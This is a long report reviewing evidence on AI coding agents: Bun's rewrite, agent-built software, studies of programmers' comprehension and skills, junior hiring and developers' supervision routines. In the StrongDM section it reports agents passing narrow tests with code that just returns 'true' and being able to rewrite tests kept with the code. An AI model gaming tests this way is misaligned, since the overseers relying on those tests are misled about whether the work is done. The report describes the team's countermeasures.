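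Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million new lines. This is a good objection, because tests that never reached a situation before the translation won't reach it afterwards. But the new code only had to behave like the old, and many of the earlier bugs were memory errors that Rust's compiler now catches in most of the program. About 4% of the Rust code is marked "unsafe", and the compiler checks less there. Kelley also calls the new code unreviewed, which overlooks the AI reviews and the parts Sumner read.

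The team also released the new version in stages. Claude Code began using it on 17 June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own installation. General release followed on 20 August with *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026).

An outside company, Prisma, ran the same script on the old and new versions. The old version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the new version's peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. This confirms that one serious leak was fixed but doesn't rule out faults elsewhere.

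Few projects have as much to check against as Bun did. It had a finished program to copy, an enormous test suite, and a creator who knew the old code well enough to recognise when the agents were going wrong.

### A healthcare platform built without reading the code

The platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied had less to be checked against. A woman with no formal training in software used coding agents to build its note-taking, scheduling and payroll tools for a healthcare practice. She couldn't have written the code herself, and she couldn't realistically review it.

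She approved the agents' approach before they started. Each change then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent. If it did, she tried it on a private copy of the site and decided whether it should go live. The agents had no access to live data. When someone found a fault, an agent fixed it, looked for similar ones and, where appropriate, added a test. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers, and she had faults recreated to check that the tests would fail.

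These checks worked well for anything she could see by using the site, but the worst failures involved things she couldn't see. Several backup monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate without counting checks that had produced no result. If 88 of 100 checks passed, two failed and ten never ran, such a report would show 98% instead of 88%.

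In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly triggered an automatic repair, which disrupted operations. The incident would have done less damage if the monitor had been able to raise an alarm but not attempt repairs.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. That is impressive for someone without training, but months of incidents and AI reviews had not produced checks for the other 15 recognised security concerns. The researchers don't claim that the platform was secure, and they can't show that her method reduced faults because the study had one operator and no comparison group.

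A programmer might have caught the backup problem by reading only the monitor, which is much shorter than the platform. When nobody can read all the code, reading the checks is a good use of limited time.

### StrongDM's rule against human review

StrongDM, a security software company, went further and prohibited people on its AI team from writing or reviewing code. McCarthy (2026), who started the team with two colleagues in July 2025, describes the rule in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. He also suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens has room for improvement.

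McCarthy's team soon found that ordinary tests weren't enough. Agents passed narrow tests by writing code that just returned "true", and they could rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A model judges each run, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team also built copies of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour and agents could try failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

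Keeping scenarios outside the codebase makes them harder to game, but an average satisfaction score can hide a serious fault. If one run in 1,000 lets a stranger into somebody's account, the score could still be 99.9%. That run might even be counted as a success, unless a scenario requires the stranger to be refused.

Accounts differ on who writes the scenarios. StrongDM says that people define what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* says that no human wrote the tests and objects that this makes it hard to trace a fault to a responsible person. McCarthy's post shows a tool for selecting and shaping "synthetic" scenarios, so perhaps models draft many of them and people choose which to keep. He doesn't report how many faults reached users, so outsiders can't compare the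 method with ordinary review.

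## Do programmers who use AI still understand their code and keep their skills?

People who have an agent write their code understand less of it afterwards, and people who let AI do the work while they learn a new tool usually learn less. Both findings come from small experiments with tasks of about an hour. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

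Not understanding a piece of code, never having learned a skill, and losing a skill are different problems. A programmer may not know how her own password-reset page stores its codes, but be able to work it out in ten minutes. If she has never written such a page, she may not be able to work it out at all. If she wrote a dozen of them before 2023 and now struggles, she has lost a skill.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

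Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board and then tested how well they understood their own code. Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files, showed each edit as a diff to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students had 50 minutes to build the game and didn't know that questions would follow.

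Agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered up to twelve questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions:

| What the question asked for | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which functions and other named parts their code contained | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets was theirs | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
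| What a piece of their code was for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if someone changed it | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The gap between the groups in overall comprehension was more than 0.8 times the typical spread of scores within them (Cohen's *d* > 0.8), which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

The agent users' result in the second row is worse than it looks, because a guess would be right half the time. If students guessed whenever they didn't know, agent users recognised their own code in about 19% of cases and chatbot users in 92%. But agent users had more to remember, with an average of 125 lines of JavaScript against 83. They predicted the effect of a change about as well as the others, though those questions may have been too easy, or the students may have known how their game behaved without knowing the code.

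Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and another way to win, using only the chatbot. Agent users scored about four percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.71). When the analysis adjusted for how well each student had done on the first task, agent users scored lower than the others. Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting from better code raised agent users' scores by about 18 points, and that understanding it less lowered them by about 20. These two estimates are less certain than the comprehension scores because the experiment randomised which tool students used, but not how well they understood their code.

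Students who put less effort into working with the agent tended to understand less. About 79% of the students' prompts to the agent just copied the task's requirements, and 25 of the 27 agent users wrote at least one such prompt. Those 25 averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. The nine who sometimes restated a requirement in technical terms averaged 74%, although they had known hardly any more about web programming beforehand.

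There is a similar pattern in how students reviewed the agent's changes. Six sometimes accepted changes automatically by typing their next request, and they averaged 62%. Seven sometimes accepted changes file by file and averaged 78%, but they also knew more at the start. Both averages were below the chatbot group's, which was roughly 84%. These groups are tiny and overlap, so the link with effort is tentative and needs further research.

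The participants were students, the game was small, and both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. Language models also wrote the questions and graded the programs, though people checked samples of both. A professional who must maintain a program for years has more reason to read it than a student earning extra credit. But a newer agent makes fewer mistakes, which probably gives its user even less reason to look at the code.

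*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) found a similar gap in an experiment with 55 students, who solved three introductory C problems using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users scored higher on the problems (89% against 69%) but lower on questions about the work, both straight afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). The gap didn't grow significantly over those two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less rather than forgotten faster.

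### Learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 people who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

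The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67% (*d* = 0.74). The often-quoted "17% lower" means 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of the group without AI. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. During the tasks, the median person without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them alone, while the median person with AI ran into one.

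AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. That gap somewhat understates how much AI helped, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, calls them mostly junior. Participants without AI did better on average at every level of experience, which suggests that experience doesn't prevent this gap when people are learning something new.

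Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find or check for errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
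| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The last three groups together averaged 69%, about the same as the 67% average for people without AI. This doesn't show that asking for explanations prevents the loss, because people chose their own way of working. If the more able half chose the more active methods, they should be compared with the more able half of the group without AI, who presumably scored well above 67%. Explanations didn't obviously help in Balepur and colleagues' experiment either, where the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on comprehension.

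Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied long-term effects by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on set problems and enter rated contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he or she looked for patterns that AI use might leave in practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries after a failure. After ChatGPT came out, users whose records showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of about 6% of the average gain.

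The link was weaker, and could be due to chance, among users who had also competed in two elite international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among those who had joined in the AI era and reached the university contest, a larger shift towards the pattern went with *higher* team scores (*p* = 0.055). Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise better and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. That may be right, but people also solve more problems at the first attempt when their skills improve or they choose easier problems, and the change in practice did not closely match the release dates of either Copilot or ChatGPT.

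### Why the way people use AI matters

AI access can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they then took without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. About 70% of them used it, most often to explain concepts.

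Programming and essay writing differ, but the two trials also gave people different goals. In the Trio trial, Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could, so any effort the AI saved could just let them finish sooner. In the essay trial, both groups studied for about the same time, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. The test covered the topic, so this extra reading and searching helped prepare them for it. In the Trio trial, AI dealt with errors that might have taught people what the quiz covered.

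The essay results also varied with how students used AI. A week later, those who had worked with it still had an advantage, while the 9% of users who had mainly had it write for them had lost theirs. Here too, students chose how to use the AI themselves.

Better evidence comes from a mathematics trial described in Fan (2026), *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, which randomised the kind of help that about a thousand high-school students received. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 assistant did 48% better than the comparison group during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Students with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better during practice and did not do detectably worse in the exam. The design of the tool therefore makes a difference, but Fan points out that the trial doesn't prove why, because a student can use hints passively and can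 also check a finished answer carefully.

The most likely explanation is that people learn from the work they do themselves. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* with 124 adults solving logic puzzles, some of whom could get an AI hint in exchange for a small penalty. People who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help tended to improve more. Once the analysis accounted for that, the number of hints they asked for made no difference. A programmer who works on a bug for twenty minutes before asking an agent may therefore learn much more than one who pastes in the error message immediately, even though both asked for help once.

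### Losing skills people already have

The evidence on skill loss among programmers is much weaker. Becker and colleagues suggested that experienced developers' unaided skills "may atrophy" as they spend more time with AI, but their trial didn't test this.

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that with AI they were less likely to step through code line by line with a debugger or to learn new programming languages. People often get worse at things they stop practising, but reports of less practice don't show that these engineers lost skills. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior developers thought AI made their learning shallower, and one sometimes felt that "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well".

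Some developers report gaining skills rather than losing them. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described doing work that had previously been beyond them. Many also described learning new skills. But someone who can now build a mobile app with an agent may not be able to build one without it, and a survey can't show whether they could.

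Studies of other occupations show that skill loss is possible but not inevitable. Yao cites a study of doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance was introduced, they found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. Because the study compared two periods, it can't rule out other causes, such as a change in patients. In a call centre, by contrast, staff who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. One possible reason for the difference is that the staff could learn good answers from the assistant's suggestions, while the doctors could rely on the AI to do some of the searching.

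### Is an agent like a compiler?

Programmers have given up skills before and gained from it. Once compilers could turn programs into machine instructions, most programmers stopped writing those instructions by hand and went on to build far larger programs. By the same reasoning, Balepur and colleagues tested students on something they may no longer need. Their results give this argument some support, since students who used agents could predict how their game would behave as well as the others, and extended it no worse.

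The usual reply is that a compiler follows fixed rules, while an agent guesses what its user wants. If a programmer writes code that makes a password-reset link expire after 3,600 seconds, any correct compiler will produce a program that does so, so she can rely on her code. If she asks an agent for "a password-reset page", the agent has to choose the expiry time.

Randomness is a side issue, because an engineer could make a model give the same answer to the same request every time and the expiry time would still be a guess. Compilers make mistakes too, but so rarely that a programmer who sees a strange result is nearly always right to suspect her own code. So far, the evidence suggests that agents are much less reliable than that. METR, for example, found that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' changes that pass the tests.

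Programmers also treat an agent's output differently from a compiler's. They can throw away compiled output because they keep the code they wrote and can compile it again at any time. They usually keep an agent's code and build on it, so the next change may start from code that nobody has read. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) said that knowing the code well helped them fix problems in live systems faster.

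Comparing agents to compilers works better the more a person has decided in advance about what the program should do. The comparison fits the translation of Bun fairly well, because the old program and its tests had already settled most of what the new one should do, but not a two-sentence request. A full specification could in principle serve as source code for agents, but someone would have to understand it, and working out every detail is a large part of programming.

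Fan raises a different doubt, about whether people will still have harder work to move on to. Earlier technologies mostly took over simpler mental work, and education moved people on to the harder work that machines couldn't do. But in an Anthropic study of about 575,000 student conversations on all subjects, the kinds of thinking students most often handed to Claude were creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%). Programmers could move up from writing machine instructions to designing programs, but agents already do some of the design as well.

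### Tools that keep people involved

Balepur and colleagues suggest that when a user pastes in a request, an agent could encourage her to review her code and rewrite the request in technical terms. They also suggest training agents to write more readable code, since students with shorter files and fewer comments understood their programs better. Some students found comments helpful, though, so removing them all would be unwise. A tool could also leave some parts of the code for the person to write.

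Anthropic notes that ChatGPT has a Study Mode and Claude Code has Learning and Explanatory modes, but its trial didn't test them. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people who used an AI system built for learning had larger immediate learning gains than people who used an ordinary assistant (*d* = 0.56, confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). The system's advantage over a language model set up as a teacher was smaller and could be due to chance, so simply instructing a model to teach may provide much of the benefit.

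Making people think harder doesn't always help. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which specific advice roughly tripled the odds that they revised their work, compared with prompts that only asked them to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the reflective prompts. A coding agent that answers every request with a question could fail for the same reason.

The larger obstacle is that people may not want these tools. Agent users in the web game experiment knew they understood less but still preferred the agent. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." A programmer with a deadline has even more reason to choose the faster mode. Most of the students also liked the idea of switching between the two tools, which would let a programmer write the unfamiliar or risky parts herself and delegate the rest. A tool might also ask her two or three questions about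 a change before she merges it, like those a model wrote for each student's own code. It would have to do this rarely, or she would soon click through the questions as people do with permission prompts.

### What would settle the question

Nobody has followed experienced programmers for several years and tested them without AI at the start and the end. A trial would need about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. That is about 29 for an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, but 400 for an effect of 0.2, which could still matter across a whole profession. Some people would also drop out or break the rules. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it.

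Asking anyone to give up AI for years is unrealistic, since many developers in METR's second trial refused to give it up for even half their tasks. A trial could instead give everyone AI and randomise whether it provides finished code or hints and comments on their own attempts. Fan proposes similar research, in which participants would consent to having their usage records linked to tests they take alone. Companies could gather weaker evidence sooner by recording how well programmers find faults when their AI tools are down.

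The tests should cover both faults in systems the programmers maintain and problems they have never seen, so that researchers can tell poor knowledge of one program from a general loss of skill. Some tests should also let the programmers use AI and include faults that the AI misses or explains wrongly. If heavy users still caught those faults as often as before, despite having forgotten how to write the code by hand, the comparison with compilers would look sound. If they caught fewer, they would have lost the skill they need to check an agent's work.

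## Will there be enough experienced programmers to check the code in ten years?

Most people who can catch an agent's mistakes started out as junior programmers, and companies have hired relatively fewer juniors since about 2022. AI is probably part of the reason, along with higher interest rates and remote work. If the slump ends soon, there will be only a few percent fewer experienced programmers in 2036 than there would have been without it. The shortfall would be much larger if the slump lasted longer, or if juniors learned more slowly because agents did their work.

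### Fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI

The best-known figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service staff, while the least exposed includes cleaners and plumbers.

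Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed jobs grew about 10% from 2022 to 2026.

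The shortfall came from hiring. Young people in exposed jobs actually left or lost them less often than before.

The 19% covers dozens of occupations rather than programmers specifically, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that young people's employment in software development also fell substantially. ADP's clients also aren't typical of employers nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only about 2 points behind in a large Census Bureau survey. Within professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are much closer, at 23 and 21 points. Many programmers work in those industries, so the ADP data are probably a better guide to programming than to the whole economy.

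Education matters more than any other factor the researchers tested. By June 2026 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 18 points, but it shrank to 9 when the researchers adjusted for the share of people in each occupation who had degrees. Perhaps something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, has hurt graduates' jobs. Or AI may be good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

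### Companies that adopted AI

Comparing companies avoids some of the problems of comparing occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn records from about 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment at these firms began to fall relative to the others at the start of 2023, and the drop reached about 9% after six quarters. Here too the main cause was slower hiring. Senior employment showed no such drop.

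That study covers every kind of job, while Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, looked at programmers, using data from 5,425 large companies that paid GitHub to host and manage their code. These companies had agreed to contract review dates before GitHub launched Copilot for large companies in January 2023. GitHub's sales staff could offer Copilot at a review, so a company with an early review date was more likely to adopt it early, for a reason unrelated to its hiring plans.

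Reviews raised the share of companies with Copilot by 19 percentage points within a year. Among companies that adopted Copilot because of the timing of these reviews, hiring of technical staff fell by 36% and hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45%. Departures didn't detectably change. Hiring of juniors who look after servers and networks didn't detectably change either, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation.

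A simple before-and-after comparison gives the opposite result, 1.8% more software engineers after adoption, because the companies that bought Copilot were already growing.

The 36% estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 3% to 65%. Contract reviews might also have affected hiring other than through Copilot, for instance by prompting managers to reconsider their whole software budget. The data end in June 2025, so they mostly reflect autocompletion and chat. It is still unknown whether agents have reduced junior hiring by more or by less.

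### Interest rates, taxes and remote work

Junior hiring began to weaken before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, cites two studies in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall before that release but after the US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic.

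Neither explanation covers the whole decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, and it was complete by late 2022. The other 17 came afterwards and continued after interest rates had peaked. Allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates changed the gap by only a tenth of a point. (The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it may miss what higher rates did to software companies.)

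Another possible cause is a tax change that, from 2022, stopped American companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software from their taxable income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that their result hardly changes when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations. This is good evidence that taxes and over-hiring in technology don't explain the decline among young accountants or receptionists. It can't show what happened to programmers, because they are excluded along with the other computer occupations.

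*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) comes closer. Employment in programming jobs kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but much more slowly, and the industries where programmers work don't explain the slowdown. That is evidence against any cause that affects a whole industry. The tax change could still be a cause, because it made software development more expensive in every industry.

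Remote work is the most serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Juniors need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder at a distance, so a company whose staff work from home has a reason to prefer experienced workers. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Analysed separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a drop of about 5 percentage points in the share of hires going to juniors by 2025. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

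The timing of the fall in junior hiring also fits remote work as an explanation. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, notes that the junior share of hires was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in jobs suited to remote work, but he found no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

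Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same adjustment with payroll data, but the gap only shrank from 18 points to 15. They also found a gap in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They attribute the disagreement between the two studies mainly to the different data. The two teams also defined juniors differently, one by age and the other by job level.

Comparing occupations may never settle this for programmers, because software developers are near the top of both rankings. Raymond and Dillon's contract dates help more, because companies with early and late reviews faced the same interest rates and tax rules in any given month, and there is no obvious reason why their remote-work policies would have varied with GitHub's sales calendar. AI has therefore probably reduced junior hiring at some large companies since 2023. But it can't have caused the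 decline in early 2022, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the total decline it caused.

### Why unemployment hasn't jumped

The job market for recent American graduates is hard but has not collapsed, even if young people are missing from exposed jobs. Unemployment among these graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before, according to SIEPR. Across all ages, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

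Both sets of findings can be true. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP data, so even a large drop in their employment barely changes the figures for a whole occupation. Official statistics also classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

Most importantly, people who can't get one job often take another. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP data fell by only about 2%. A computer science graduate who becomes a teacher isn't unemployed, but she won't be reviewing code in 2036. The supply of reviewers depends on how many people start as programmers, which a steady unemployment rate doesn't show.

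### How many reviewers would be missing?

A simple model with illustrative numbers gives a sense of scale. Suppose 100 people become programmers every year and each works for 33 years, spending the first eight learning enough to review other people's code and the remaining 25 as a reviewer. There are then always 25 year-groups of reviewers, or 2,500 people.

Now suppose only 50 people start in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, after which hiring recovers. Nothing happens to the number of reviewers until 2032. For three years, 50 new ones qualify instead of 100, and by 2036 there are 2,350, or 6% fewer than there would have been. Other assumptions give these results:

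| Assumption | Reviewers in 2036 | Reviewers in 2046 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry halves for three years | −6% | −6% |
| Entry falls by 19% for three years | −2% | −2% |
| Entry halves and never recovers | −10% | −30% |
| Entry halves for three years, and learning takes ten years | −14% | −14% |
| Entry halves for three years, and learning takes six years | +2% | +2% |

The second row is closer to the payroll data. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 started work after ChatGPT came out, so a 19% shortfall in their employment suggests that hiring also fell by roughly 19%, if it fell evenly. Raymond and Dillon estimate a 45% drop, which is nearer to half, but only at certain companies.

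The number of experienced programmers in 2036 depends most on how long they take to learn. If learning takes two years longer, two full year-groups, or 200 people, won't qualify in time, which is more than the 150 lost if hiring is halved for three years. In experiments, people learned less when AI did the work, so there may be fewer reviewers as well as less skilled ones. The number in 2046 depends more on whether hiring recovers.

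The model leaves out how much code needs checking, which could matter more than everything in the table. With 6% fewer reviewers, each has about 6% more to check, whereas each reviewer's load doubled at the company with the doubling target.

### Could the shortage take care of itself?

Agents may do much of the reviewing. If the amount of code stayed the same, they would need to take over only about a seventh of what people now check to offset the worst projection for 2036. But companies still reserve some changes for people, such as those to payments and access rules, and these need the most experienced reviewers, who take the longest to replace.

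Juniors may also learn faster with AI. In a call-centre study that SIEPR describes, an AI assistant helped new and less skilled staff resolve 30% more problems an hour, and staff overall 15% more. If a similar effect shortened a programmer's training from eight years to six, it would more than make up for three years of halved hiring. But resolving more problems doesn't show that staff learned faster, and the trials with programmers suggest that they learn less when AI writes the code.

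Companies may start hiring juniors again. Hosseini and Lichtinger were surprised by how soon junior hiring fell, given how little the tools of early 2023 could do. They suggest that companies hired fewer juniors because of what they expected AI to do later. If those expectations were too high, the decline could be temporary. SIEPR reports that job advertisements for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the year to mid-2026.

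Cheaper software could also raise demand. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that earlier productivity gains led to more developers because people wanted much more software once it got cheaper and better. But if AI halves the work in each program, people have to want more than twice as much software before employment rises. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, are confident about the future of the profession as a whole. Still, companies could employ more programmers without hiring more beginners. After adopting Copilot, the companies in Raymond and Dillon's study hired more senior people for the jobs that involve the most coding.

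If remote work is a large part of the problem, companies could easily remedy some of it by bringing juniors and their mentors into the office on the same days, without giving up remote work. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which female software engineers got more feedback when they sat near their colleagues, and the youngest benefited most. In another study, one office day a month improved productivity and contact with managers compared with fully remote work.

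Each company has a reason to let others pay for training juniors, because a programmer it trains for eight years may leave for a competitor that trained nobody. A shortage of experienced programmers would raise their pay and make training worthwhile again, but a company that noticed the shortage in 2034 and hired graduates that year would not get its first new reviewers until 2042. Students may also respond to a bad job market by choosing other degrees, so there could be fewer applicants when companies want them back.

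## What do software developers do now that agents write the code?

Developers who rely on agents mostly describe what they want and check the result. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Some engineers consider this a promotion to design and judgement. A gloomier view is that developers are now responsible for work they can't understand, and that agents will take over the planning next. No published figures yet show whether people's share of the planning is falling.

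### A working day

In *We don't write code anymore*, Quigley describes how his team works at the software company Sanity. The engineers all have at least ten years' experience. When he asked them how much code they still wrote by hand, one said 1%. Another had tried writing code directly but drifted back to the agent. Quigley manages the team and still codes, and his own AI use costs about $2,000 a month.

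The best description of the routine comes from Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, published in September. They watched 19 experienced developers spend about 40 minutes on tasks of their own with their usual agents, then had each one draw a diagram of how they supervised the work. The researchers combined the results into seven stages. They then looked for the same stages in 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, and the last column counts the passages they marked in the first 30 threads:

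| Stage | What the developer does | Passages on Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and what counts as finished | 204 |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning and watches its edits | 73 |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | 74 |
| Review | Reads the diff, runs tests or tries the feature | 366 |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | 127 |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code herself | 40 |
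| Update assets | Adds lessons to files that agents will use next time | 230 |

The counts measure what people write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. Park and colleagues also picked the threads with the most discussion of supervision, so the users in them are probably unusually careful.

The stages adapt an older framework, by Sheridan, for people who supervise autopilots and industrial robots. Those supervisors make a plan and then translate it into commands for the machine. A coding agent can act on a plan in plain English, so for most of the 19 developers, planning and instructing had become one step. (They had seen Sheridan's framework before drawing their diagrams, which may have made the two look more alike.)

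Developers seem to spend little time watching agents work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. The researchers suspect this was because developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly. In the later study by Park and colleagues, one developer planned the next task while an agent ran, and another sometimes watched YouTube.

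Another reason to split work into small tasks is that each one leaves fewer important technical decisions open to the agent. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had learned not to leave an agent completely alone on a large job, because it would decide an important technical question one way in one part of the project and another way elsewhere hours later.

It also produces less to read. Quigley aims for pull requests of about 500 lines, tolerates 1,000, and thinks the process has failed if one reaches 10,000. Even 500 lines is reportedly more than reviewers handle well at one time. Claude recently split a large change into a series of pull requests without Quigley telling it how, and had answered comments from AI reviewers before he looked at any of them.

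How closely developers read an agent's code depends on what the code is for. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "I read every single line," because coworkers in meetings rely on the author to know exactly how the code works. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Corrections add to the reading because an agent that fixes one problem may change something else, so a careful developer has to reread the whole diff. Many developers find it quicker to make a very small change themselves than to describe it to an agent.

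Quigley insists that anyone who sends a colleague a pull request must know what changed and why, and be ready to vouch for it. After release, he has agents keep looking for bugs and checking whether customers use the new feature, then decides what to do next with the agents' help.

### Specification-driven development

A specification describes what the software must do and is written before the code or separately from it. In specification-driven development, the developer writes a specification, usually with an agent's help, has an agent build the software from it, and checks the result against it.

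Suppose the programmer asks for this: "When someone resets their password, make them log in again." An agent could reasonably write either of two programs:

```
Program A
  save the new password
  show the login page

Program B
  save the new password
  log the account out on every device
  show the login page
```

Both programs meet the requirement in the sentence, and both pass a test that resets a password and checks for the login page. But if a stranger is already logged in to the account on another device, only program B logs the stranger out.

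A short specification settles it:

- After a reset, log the account out on every device.
- The work is done when a phone that was logged in before the reset asks for the new password.
- Don't change the ordinary login page.

Developers in both studies described writing similar instructions for agents. One developer writes down the situation, the success criteria and the cautions. Some Reddit users list the files an agent may edit and what it must leave alone.

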